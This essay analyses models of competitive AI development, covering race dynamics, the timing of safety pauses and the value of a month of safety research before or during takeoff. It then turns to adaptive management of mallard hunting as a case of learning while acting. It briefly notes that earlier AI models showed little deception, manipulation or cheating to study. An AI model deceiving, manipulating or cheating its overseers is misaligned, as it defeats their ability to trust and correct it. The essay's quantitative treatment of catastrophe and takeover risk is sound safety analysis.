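Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, will not slow the race by itself, because it raises only people's estimate of *D*. A real accident would probably also lower their estimate of *π*. If that fell from 80% to 40%, the threshold would double from 12.5 to 25 even with full cancellation, which is a modest deterrent. A warning can also backfire, because a company that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has more reason to deploy first as *D* rises. Suppose it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 75%. With *D* at 300, deploying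 first reduces its expected loss by 15, which is more than the cost of 10, so it would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value.

Tan thinks the race will slow only if the payoffs change. Whoever deploys an unsafe system could face a penalty of twice *D*. The money would have to be posted in advance, because the penalty would be impossible to collect after a true catastrophe. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize, and with the numbers above and *D* at 300, the loser would need about 46% of it.

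### Rivals who can see each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how a rival responds when a company stops, which Tan leaves out. Two companies advance a technology until each stops for good. The more advanced company's level of technology determines the hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both companies' profits. If both stop before a disaster, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

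Suppose each company sees immediately when the other stops. At some point the hazard exceeds the proportional gain in profit from pushing further, and from then on a company left racing alone would stop in its own interest. Its rival knows this and can stop first without being left behind, so both stop by that point. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, the latest stopping date is about 3.5 units of time. Doubling the hazard brings it forward to 1.7, and quadrupling it makes both companies stop at once. Danger therefore restrains the race in this paper, though the result is not strictly the opposite of Tan's, because Fudenberg and Koh vary the chance of disaster and Tan varies its size.

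If news travels too slowly, a company that stops falls behind while its rival races on unaware, and in some equilibria neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each company thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. Better monitoring can even make things worse for a while, because each company is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

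In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let companies slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady pace. They assume that the danger appears only when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety. If the hazard is low, companies race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what they expect of each other. If it is high, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is. In one example, the boundaries between these cases are hazards of 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half the companies' top speed. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 when safety advances at 90% of top speed, because companies then give up less by keeping pace.

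This is only partly reassuring. If capabilities are already far enough ahead of safety, companies race even when they follow the cooperative strategy, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Also, when companies can see only the models their rivals have released, a company that cheats can build a lead with hidden models before anyone responds. At moderate hazards, keeping pace can then fail if too much time passes between building a model and releasing it.

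### How much of the danger does each company count?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives another reason why the catastrophe need not cancel out. Tan's game has one dangerous deployment, which happens no matter who makes it. In Gan's model, each of three companies adds to the danger through its own research, so a company that slows down alone removes some of the danger even if its rivals carry on. But it removes only its own third, while giving up all the benefit of arriving sooner and some of its chance of winning the market.

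Gan expresses this as a hurdle, which is how much another month of delay must cut cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up over takeoff) to be worthwhile. The hurdle is 0.0025 under a common rule for all three companies and about 0.083, or 33 times as high, for a company in the race. Most of the difference comes from the prize for getting ahead. If AI became twice as dangerous, each month of delay would remove twice as much hazard, while the hurdle would stay the same. Under the model's main assumptions, the companies would therefore slow down, though by much less than would be best for them jointly.

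| What drives the companies | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race as it is | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The top row is an input, not a finding. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of the prize until the companies chose to race that fast. The other rows depend on those choices and on how much safety research lowers the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, and the prize would explain less than half of the gap on average, instead of about two thirds.

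Two of Gan's results bear on the case for an early start. The first is that mild restraint has little effect because of an overhang. Compute keeps growing in the model whatever the companies do, so a company that halves the share of its compute that it spends on research delays the end of takeoff only from 18 months to 22. The second is that restraint by one company also has little effect. If a single company cut its research almost to nothing, its rivals would reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%.

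### Which assumptions matter most?

In every model that includes private companies, the companies can go faster than is good for everyone involved. In all the models, learning is useful only while somebody can still hold back. Their other conclusions differ because of a few identifiable assumptions.

| Question | Answer | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a pause teach people anything? | Yes, for Acemoglu and Lensman | News comes with time |
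| | Little, for Gans | News comes only with use, unless laboratories can replace it |
| Should pessimists deploy in order to learn? | Often | They can withdraw the technology |
| | Rarely | They can't |
| Does a worse danger slow a race? | No, for Tan | The rival will deploy anyway |
| | Yes, for Fudenberg and Koh | The rival sees a stop and responds |
| | Somewhat, for Gan | Each company's own speed adds to the danger |

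Gans's assumptions seem the most realistic for harms that people can notice and undo, and in those cases they support deploying early. For a takeover, which people can't undo, the same assumptions support partial deployment at most, and only when the odds of harm are already fairly low.

The race models also bear on the probability that a company acts on a live warning in time, which the earlier example took as given. In that example, deploying in steps beat studying first if this probability was above about one third. On Tan's assumptions it is close to zero, however clear the warning, because a company that stops only lets a rival win. If companies can quickly verify that a rival has stopped, and believe that the danger is high, it could be well above a third. Deploying AI to learn is therefore a much better bet when companies can check whether their rivals have stopped than when they have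 to guess.

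## Is a month of safety research worth more before takeoff or during it?

Slower progress helps only if people learn something useful in the extra time, and what they can learn depends on which AI systems they have to study. This is why Amodei likens a 2023 pause to experiments on bacteria. The models of that year were not capable of much deception, manipulation or cheating, so researchers had almost none of those behaviours to study. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

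By this argument, research becomes more productive as takeoff approaches. The AI Futures Project expects time to keep gaining value during takeoff, because going too quickly is more dangerous near the end and people then have smarter AI systems to help with alignment and governance. For this reason, the group criticizes one of its own proposals, a fixed limit on the share of compute that companies spend on capability research. Most of the extra time under such a limit comes at fairly low capability levels, which the group calls "the opposite of what we want". It would rather limit risk directly, so that companies slow down most when their systems are most dangerous.

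The 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's race model come from the group's worked example. The group suggests that by limiting each company's risk, the United States could cut that chance to about 40% and stay ahead of China, which would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The limit would average roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

That limit has to depend on how long takeoff lasts. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the total risk is about 42% after 18 months and about 60% after 30. A slower takeoff can be safer only if the monthly risk falls as takeoff gets longer.

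The group also gives good reasons to begin pacing early, even if research is more productive later. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or companies may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone accepts that the agreed one has been reached. Starting early also gives regulators practice.

### Work that gains from an early start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best time to do work depends on the kind of work. He agrees with Amodei about direct research. Ord argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

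Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction does more good the sooner it happens, and early training and better organisation bring benefits for longer. Recruitment can compound, and Ord suggested that an extra hour of it might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, with each stage finished before the next can start. Ord was least certain about this reason, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

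He was writing when the median expert in a survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. With takeoff much closer, both sides of his comparison have weakened. Researchers can see the problem more clearly, so they are less likely to work on the wrong thing, but investments have less time to grow. A field that grows by 20% a year becomes six times as large in ten years and only 1.4 times as large in two. The argument from sequence has held up better. If a line of research needs three years of successive steps, adding researchers won't fit it into an 18-month takeoff unless AI speeds up every step.

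Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will have transformative effects, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work between them. It is a reason for a field to do some work that produces results soon and some that is useful only if takeoff is years away.

### Hurrying, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, leaving out future generations. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it arrives safely, because medicine would stop them from ageing. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone at once. Someone who also cares about future generations would demand much better odds.

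If safety work is lowering the risk, waiting may be better than launching immediately. Let *P* be the current risk, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *d* the share of people who die each year. Another year of waiting removes about *rP* of risk. But it also costs *d*(1 − *P*), because some people who would have gained from a successful launch die first. The two balance when

*P* = *d* / (*d* + *r*).

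With *d* at 2.5% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, this gives about 19%. Bostrom's exact formula, which includes deaths after the launch, gives 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, people should wait only about eight months.

The 2.5% annual death rate looks too high. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over a remaining life of 40 years, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that rate, his formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the model still overstates the harm of short delays by a factor of about three.

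Later versions let the speed of safety progress change. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists and researchers can test the real system under controlled conditions. This is a burst of rapid progress that slows as they solve the easier problems. He assumes these rates:

| Period | Length | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| First months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% |
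| Next year | 1 year | 25% |
| Next five years | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | No limit | 2% |

The first 1.3 years with the real system cut the risk by 48%, while five years of preparation at 10% a year cut it by 41%. Year for year, this early work with the real system reduces risk nearly five times as fast as preparation does. After those 1.3 years, a year with the real system is worth no more than a year of preparation. Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea and did not measure them.

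It can be best to hurry to AGI and then pause. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and AGI would normally arrive in five years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that people who can't change that date should pause for 3.6 months after AGI arrives. If they could have AGI immediately, they should take it and then pause for 1.3 years. The table shows the risk at launch for these plans and three others.

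| Plan | Launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| AGI now, no pause | Now | 20% |
| AGI now, then pause 1.3 years | Year 1.3 | 10.5% |
| AGI in five years, no pause | Year 5 | 11.8% |
| AGI in five years, then pause 3.6 months | Year 5.3 | 8.2% |
| AGI in five years, then pause 1.3 years | Year 6.3 | 6.2% |

Hurrying raises the risk from 8.2% to 10.5%. It still comes out ahead in Bostrom's model, which also discounts future years at 3%, because the launch comes four years sooner, before many people now alive have died. People who only wanted to avoid a catastrophe would keep the five years of preparation and take the long pause as well. If the risk starts at 80%, the chance to hurry no longer changes the best launch date in this scenario.

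The case for hurrying also depends heavily on being able to pause. If a rival makes a pause impossible, people who hurried face a 20% risk, compared with 11.8% for people who spent five years preparing. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use some of its lead to pause, but he puts current leads at a few months. That might be long enough for a pause through the first 0.3 years of the windfall, but probably not through the year that follows.

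In another version, decision-makers don't know how dangerous the system is and use tests to find out. When AGI arrives, its risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk, and the system fails with a probability equal to its risk at that moment. A failure multiplies the odds that the risk is 50% rather than 5% by ten, but only doubles the odds that it is 20% rather than 10%. The tests therefore make it much easier to spot a terrible system than to tell two fairly dangerous ones apart.

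With tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed launch date. In the scenario with five years of preparation, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario with no preparation before AGI arrives, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk slightly, because people no longer hold back fairly safe systems for as long as dangerous ones. Tests improve the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%.

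### The value of one month

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for the value of a month at any point in takeoff. If the total hazard over takeoff is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so the AI Futures Project's 75% corresponds to *H* = 1.386.

Suppose a company stops making its AI more capable for one month. It keeps running its current models and doing safety research, and then continues exactly as it would have done, a month late. This has two effects:

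1. The month's research removes a share *m* of all later hazard. If *A* is the hazard still ahead, this saves about *mA*.
2. The current models run for an extra month, which adds *w*, the hazard of standing still.

The value of the month is therefore

*mA* − *w*.

Gan's *w* is different from the *w* used earlier for the ratio between takeoff years and preparation years. At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month is worth 0.119 − 0.002, or about 0.117. That would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

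A longer pause reduces hazard by less per month, because research in the later months has less hazard left to remove. A twelve-month pause at the start has about 7.5 times the effect of a one-month pause. It lowers total hazard by 0.875 and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

The table shows the formula's results along Gan's 18-month path. The last column shows how productive research would have to be, relative to the start, for a month's pause to be worth 0.117 again.

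| Month | Hazard ahead (*A*) | Saved by research (*mA*) | Cost of standing still (*w*) | Value | Productivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 1.06 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1.27 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 1.9 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 5.3 |

The value of a month of safety research falls slowly over the first year. If better AI makes that research 27% more productive by month 12, a month then is worth as much as one at the start. This requirement is modest, which supports much of what the AI Futures Project says about late months. The support does not extend to the very end, because by month 17 research would have to be more than five times as productive for a month to be worth as much as one at the start.

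The value of pausing for another month turns negative at month 15.9, when about two thirds of the total hazard still lies ahead. A month of research removes only about 8% of later hazard, and by then the current models are dangerous enough that running them for another month adds more hazard than the research removes. The date depends only weakly on the speed of learning. If the company moves its capability research compute into safety during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and the value turns negative at month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns half as fast, and the date moves to month 14.8.

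Gan's result differs from Bostrom's largely because of *w*. In Gan's model, a paused company keeps operating its latest system, while Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, with the system under controlled conditions. If a company could remove about 70% of the danger of running its models at month 17, for example by withdrawing them from customers and limiting what they can reach, a pause would be worthwhile again. But the company would have to keep most of the models' help with research, since that help is a main reason for valuing late months.

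The earliest pause in this scenario falls at the start of takeoff, but the formula also gives a rough value for a month of preparation before then. If the weaker models of that time pose no danger and research on them is as productive as research during takeoff, a month of preparation is worth 0.119, slightly more than any month of takeoff. If research on them is only a tenth as productive, which is Ord's figure, a month of preparation is worth about 0.012, and a month of takeoff is worth more until about month 15.6. For direct research, the choice between preparation and takeoff therefore depends mostly on how much people can learn from weaker models.

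### A late start with more compute

A company that pauses doesn't have to rush afterwards. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that, at full speed, half of it goes to capability research. After a year's pause the company has four times as much compute, so it needs only an eighth of it to do the same research at each stage. It can then follow its original path exactly, a year late, and use the spare compute for safety or customers, a strategy Gan calls "learn-then-replay".

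In the most cautious version, the company spends all its compute on safety for a year. It then gives 12.5% to capability research and the rest to safety until takeoff ends at month 30. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so giving safety 20 times its usual share makes safety research only 2.74 times as fast. The chance of catastrophe still falls to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. But customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

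A version that gives up less service value spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then divides compute between capability research (21%), safety (40%) and customers (39%). It reduces five-year service value by 4.1% and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity.

These plans rely on the same growth in compute that makes people worry about an overhang, and they work only if the company keeps most of the new compute out of capability research. If it pauses for a year and then spends half its compute on capability research again, takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the company gains twelve months at the start but loses nearly seven during takeoff.

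In Gan's scenario, catching up after a pause does less damage than one might expect. If the company moves its research compute into safety for a year and then follows its original path, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%. If it makes almost the same pause but returns to its full research share, the chance falls to 20%. The gap is small partly because Gan assumes that half of the danger comes from capability gains regardless of their speed. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if speed itself is dangerous, which is what people who worry about an overhang believe.

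A company can also do more safety research without delaying AI progress. In the companion paper on how a company divides its compute, Gan considers taking the extra compute from customers, which leaves every capability on schedule. Using more of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff. The advantage of using it early disappears if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough.

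### When should a year-long pause begin?

Gan tests the timing of a single 12-month pause, during which the company moves its capability research compute into safety. Waiting could be better because stronger models may make research more productive, and because early findings may not hold for the much stronger models that come later. Amodei's bacteria comparison suggests both, since experimenting on bacteria is a slow way to learn about people and most of the results would not carry over.

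| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

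An immediate pause is best in the first two cases. In the third, waiting two months gains only 0.03 points. Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes three times as productive and half of early knowledge fades. The best time to start is then halfway through takeoff, which gains about three points over an immediate pause.

A 27% rise in productivity could make a single month of research at month 12 as valuable as one at the start, but even tripling productivity isn't enough for a year-long pause. If all the knowledge lasts, such a pause at the start already removes 89% of later hazard, so more productive research has little left to remove. The test is therefore less informative about short delays, such as a wait of 60 to 90 days between models, where better research tools could more easily justify starting late.

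The choice also depends on how much people lose if they guess wrong. If they pause at once and the last row is true, they lose about three points. If they wait until month 9.2 and the first row is true, they lose about nine, because Gan's formula gives a fall of about 51 points instead of 60. Someone unsure which of these two rows is true should therefore wait only if they think the last is at least three times as likely as the first.

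A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting to pause. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the best month to start the pause in the last row moves to month 26, and waiting until then gains about six points instead of three. An immediate pause is still best if research productivity doesn't change and all early knowledge lasts.

A limit on monthly hazard can push the pause later still. Under the last row's assumptions and a limit of 0.15 a month, the company stays within the limit only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Any earlier, and too much of the knowledge fades before the most dangerous models arrive; any later, and the company has already broken the limit. Under Gan's stricter limit for the main scenario, 0.049 a month for all companies together, no start date works for this kind of pause. A company would also have to keep spending heavily on safety after the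 pause.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes the sizes in this scenario as "judgments, not estimates", and the AI Futures Project offered its own figures only as examples. Nobody has measured *m*. Gan chose it so that a year's pause at the start of takeoff would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, so the conclusion that such a pause is valuable follows from that choice.

Gan's choice to credit the whole improvement to a pause at the start also doesn't fit its source well. The AI Futures Project expected to reach 40% by limiting risk, which would slow companies mostly late in takeoff. The formula is more informative about how the value of a month changes during takeoff, but this depends on further assumptions about how steeply the hazard rises, including that three quarters of it falls in the last three months.

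Many people think the overall risk is lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the chance at full speed were 25% and *m* stayed the same, a month at the start would be worth 0.024 instead of 0.117. The value would still turn negative at month 15.9, because the hazard ahead and the hazard of standing still would shrink together.

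A lower *m* weakens the case for delay more. If safety research taught people nothing, any pause after which the company resumed its old path would only add danger. In one of Gan's examples, a rule limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

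Researchers can't easily measure how much a month of their work reduces the chance of a takeover. But they can get some evidence on whether early research stays useful by checking whether safety methods that worked on last year's models still work on this year's. If most do, the case for starting early is much stronger.

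## What does learning while acting look like when it works?

Wildlife managers have made a similar check for decades, comparing what they expected an animal population to do with what it did. In adaptive management, people manage a natural resource through a planned series of experiments, using the results to adjust the next decision. The ecologist C. S. Holling set out the approach in a 1978 book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, developed its mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986).

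A manager who learns passively chooses whatever looks best for the resource and learns from the result. One who learns actively sometimes accepts a worse result for a while to learn faster, for example by pushing a population to an unusual size to see how births and deaths respond. Koons, Riecke and colleagues (2022) point out in *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* that passive learning may be slower because managers tend to make the same choice under the same conditions, and then can't separate the effects of the choice from those of the conditions.

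The standard example of success is the regulation of duck hunting in North America. Since 1995 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has set the yearly hunting rules through a passive programme called adaptive harvest management.

### What the dispute was about

Hunters, managers and scientists had argued for decades about how much hunting reduces duck numbers. According to *Protocol and Practice in the Adaptive Management of Waterfowl Harvests*, managers at the time also lacked well-defined aims and learned little from the hunting seasons they set. The adaptive management programme has focused on mallards that breed in the middle of the continent, because mallards are a large part of the US harvest and have usually been a good guide to other species.

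Part of the argument was about deaths. Suppose that 30 of every 100 ducks would die in a year without hunting, and that hunters shoot 10. If hunting deaths are additive, the other 90 ducks die at the usual rate, so 63 survive instead of 70. If hunting deaths are compensatory, the remaining ducks have more food and space, only 20 of them die, and 70 survive as before. (Compensation has a limit, since hunters could shoot more ducks than would have died anyway.)

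The rest was about births. If ducks raise many more young per bird when the population is smaller, they soon replace the ones that hunters took. If they raise only slightly more, the population recovers slowly.

Combining two views of deaths with two views of births gives four models. Seasons should be most cautious under the model with additive deaths and weak dependence, and most generous under the one with compensatory deaths and strong dependence. The Service gave each model a weight of 25% without trying to settle the argument first, then updated the weights using the yearly counts.

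### One year of the programme

Nichols, Runge and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive harvest management of North American waterfowl populations*, describe the original cycle:

1. In May, crews count ducks and ponds from the air across the breeding grounds, and ground crews estimate how many birds the aircraft missed. Leg bands and hunter surveys show how many ducks hunters take.
2. A computer works out the best season for each combination of ducks, ponds and model weights. The original aim was the largest total harvest over the long run, with less value on ducks shot when the population was likely to fall below a conservation goal.
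3. In late summer, the Service picks one of a few fixed packages of rules.
4. Each model predicts the number of mallards next May. After the new count, models that predicted well gain weight and the others lose it.

Jim Nichols, who helped develop the programme, defends its reliance on models in the Ducks Unlimited Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 11*. He argues that managing without a model is like letting a monkey flip a coin to pick the action.

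In the states along the Mississippi, a restrictive duck season lasts 30 days with a limit of three ducks a day, a moderate one lasts 45 days with a limit of six, and a liberal one lasts 60 days with a limit of six. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) includes the full decision table for 2025. With 5 million mallards, the best season was restrictive at up to 4.5 million ponds, moderate at about 5 million, and liberal at 5.5 million or more. With 6 million mallards, it was liberal at every pond count in the table. The latest count was 6.61 million mallards, so the table prescribed a liberal season.

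The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service now decides before the spring count instead of after it, which adds a year's lag. Its *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026), for example, informs the 2027–28 season. Simulations suggested the lag would make little difference to results, probably because duck numbers seldom change drastically in a year.

### A round of updating

Suppose there are only two models, one additive and one compensatory, each with a weight of 50%. The additive model predicts 7 million mallards next spring, and the compensatory model predicts 8 million. Both predictions have a typical error of 1 million (one standard deviation of a bell curve). The survey then finds 7 million.

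The additive model was exactly right, and the compensatory model missed by one standard deviation. On a bell curve, a miss of that size is 0.61 times as probable as a perfect hit. Bayes' theorem multiplies each model's old weight by the probability it gave to the result, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The additive model's new weight is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.61) = 0.62

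and the compensatory model's is 0.38. A second year with the same predictions and the same count would raise the additive model to 73%, and after six such years it would pass 95%.

Learning is faster when the predictions are further apart, because the evidence from each year grows with the square of the gap. If they differed by a quarter of a million mallards instead of a million, reaching 95% would take more than 90 years. An active manager could widen the gap by choosing unusually long or short hunting seasons.

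The assumed error matters just as much. If the typical error were 0.3 million instead of 1 million, a single survey would raise the probability of the additive model from 50% to 99.6%. People who underestimate the error in their predictions will therefore think they have learned much more than they have.

An 18-month AI takeoff with a round of tests every 60 to 90 days would allow six to nine rounds. That might be enough to settle a dispute about the danger, but only if the two sides make clearly different predictions about the next model.

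### Twenty-four years of weights

In practice, the models' weights changed too fast at first. *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests* (Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky, 2002) reports that the first update, in 1996, raised the combined weight of the two additive models from 50% to more than 99.9%. The calculation left out some of the error in the models' survival and breeding rates, so ordinary prediction errors counted as strong evidence.

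In 2002 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service changed the calculation to include all sources of prediction error. It also corrected the models, which had overestimated the growth rate of the mallard population by 11%. The table shows the weights before and after the change.

| Year | Hunting deaths are additive | Breeding depends only weakly on numbers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% | Starting weights |
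| 2000 | over 99.9% | 8% | Johnson and colleagues |
| 2003 | 58% | 91% | U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service |
| 2007 | 60% | 90% | U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service |
| 2019 | 72% | over 99% | U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service |

Between 2000 and 2003, the favoured view of breeding reversed. Most of the reversal probably came from the new method, because the weights under that method hardly moved until the 1999 count. Learning was also uneven from year to year. Nichols and colleagues found that 1998 and 2003 were relatively informative, while several other years did little to distinguish between the models.

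The programme has learned much more slowly about hunting deaths. The additive view took 24 years to go from 50% to 72%, a shift that would take about two years in the two-model example.

Even that evidence is less solid than it looks. The Service sets seasons according to the number of ducks and ponds, so years with generous seasons differ from other years in more than their hunting rules. Koons and colleagues suggest that the additive models may be favoured partly because none of the four models makes natural deaths depend directly on crowding. *Evaluating mallard adaptive management models with time series (2004)* tested the updating on simulated data and warned of "erroneous learning", in which the weights come to favour a model that did not generate the data.

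Weights also compare the models only with each other, so a model can get the highest weight just by being the least bad. Koons and colleagues tested the models against a much simpler forecast, that next year's number of mallards will equal this year's. From 1996 to 2019, this forecast was as accurate as the leading model, and its systematic bias was less than a sixth as large. It can't replace the models, because managers can't use it to predict the effect of a longer hunting season. But it is embarrassing that the leading model was no more accurate after two decades, and the simple forecast would have been easy to include from the start.

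By the 2024 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had replaced the four models with one that uses more of the survey and banding data. According to the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024*, the new model estimates how strongly hunting affects survival and how strongly population size affects breeding. The old models allowed only two answers to each question, and the truth may well lie between them.

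### What changed in the rules

For mallards, the updating has seldom visibly changed the season. The Service had only liberal seasons to study from 1998 to 2023, and according to its report for 2025, it still had no experience with moderate or restrictive seasons under the current packages. A waterfowl official at the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission says seasons have been liberal since 1995, through both high and low counts of ducks and ponds.

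Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports that mallards have become scarcer, but the run has continued. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* forecasts another liberal season in 2027–28. Scientists quoted there blame the decline on drought and wetland loss, and think water on the prairies affects yearly duck numbers far more than current levels of hunting do.

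Several changes to the packages came from negotiation rather than the weights. In 1997 the Service added days and ducks to the moderate and liberal packages and created a "very restrictive" one. In 2003 it dropped the very restrictive package at the request of the Flyway Councils, regional bodies that help set the rules. Hunters would have taken nearly as many ducks under that package as under the restrictive one. The councils also persuaded the Service not to close the season when there were at least 5.5 million mallards.

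Managers did learn something from the programme about a change they made in 2002, when they let moderate and liberal seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. An earlier analysis had suggested that the share of mallards shot by hunters would rise by about 15% as a result. By 2023, the estimate from banded birds was about 4%. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service warns that only a controlled experiment could measure the effect reliably, but the first estimate now looks much too high.

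Rules for other ducks have changed more. The daily limit on pintails rose from one for 2024 to three for 2025, even though the count fell from 2.22 million to 1.97 million. The Service had adopted a new population model and, after long discussions with the Flyway Councils, a new strategy that allowed a three-bird limit. It is treating the strategy as a trial, which is closer to active management than anything it has done with mallards. After three seasons with the higher limit, managers will evaluate the results before deciding whether to keep it.

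Managers of black ducks have also used their data to drop a hypothesis from their model. They had suspected that competition from mallards held the population back, and the model included that effect. In 2023 they found that leaving it out made no appreciable difference to the model's predictions, so they removed it.

### What was the information worth?

Johnson and colleagues compared the average harvest if managers knew for certain which of the four mallard models was right with the average harvest under the best fixed strategy for managers who expected never to find out. The difference is the value of perfect information, which was 60 units in the earlier example of a dangerous technology.

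If managers could control the harvest exactly and wanted only to maximise it, perfect information would add about 90,000 mallards a year, or just under 4%. Under the real packages and the real aim, it would add only about 20,000, or a little over 1%. Johnson and colleagues put the associated economic output at about $16 million and $4 million a year. (Economic output includes spending that hunters might otherwise have done elsewhere, so the net benefit was probably smaller.)

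The results for each model show why the second figure is so low.

| Model that is right | Harvest if managers know it | Harvest if they never find out |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory deaths, strong dependence | 1.65 million | 1.65 million |
| Compensatory deaths, weak dependence | 2.21 million | 2.21 million |
| Additive deaths, strong dependence | 1.28 million | 1.28 million |
| Additive deaths, weak dependence | 1.42 million | 1.32 million |

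For three of the four models, the strategy designed without knowing which model was right did as well, to two decimal places, as the strategy designed for that model. In those cases, settling a decades-long dispute would hardly have changed the harvest. Johnson and colleagues wrote that the low value of settling it surprised them.

The exception is the model with additive deaths and weak dependence, which had gained most of the weight by 2019. If that model is right, knowing it from the start would have been worth about 100,000 mallards a year, or nearly 8% of the harvest. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from the models before their 2002 corrections. Still, an average over all the models can hide one in which the information matters a lot.

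Learning faster would not have helped much either. Johnson and colleagues compared the best active strategy with the passive one and found that the share of mallards hunters would take differed by less than one percentage point on average, and by about ten points at most. They thought short experiments with the rules might bring significant benefits, but that hunters and politicians would probably not accept the experiments.

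*Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* notes that learning which model is right has little practical value if the rival models predict the same outcomes. Duck managers were close to this situation because one sufficiently cautious strategy worked under nearly every model. With the dangerous technology, by contrast, knowing the truth could reverse the company's choice and prevent a disaster. So the duck programme is good evidence that people can learn while they act, but weak evidence about how much that learning is worth when a mistake would be disastrous.

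### Why the programme lasted

Nichols and colleagues call the programme successful mainly because it survived politically and made decisions transparent. Disputes that had mixed up biology and values became disputes about aims and about which seasons to offer. Five features helped:

- Feedback came every year. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces yearly rulemaking with a memorandum every three years, but keeps yearly decisions on harvest levels.
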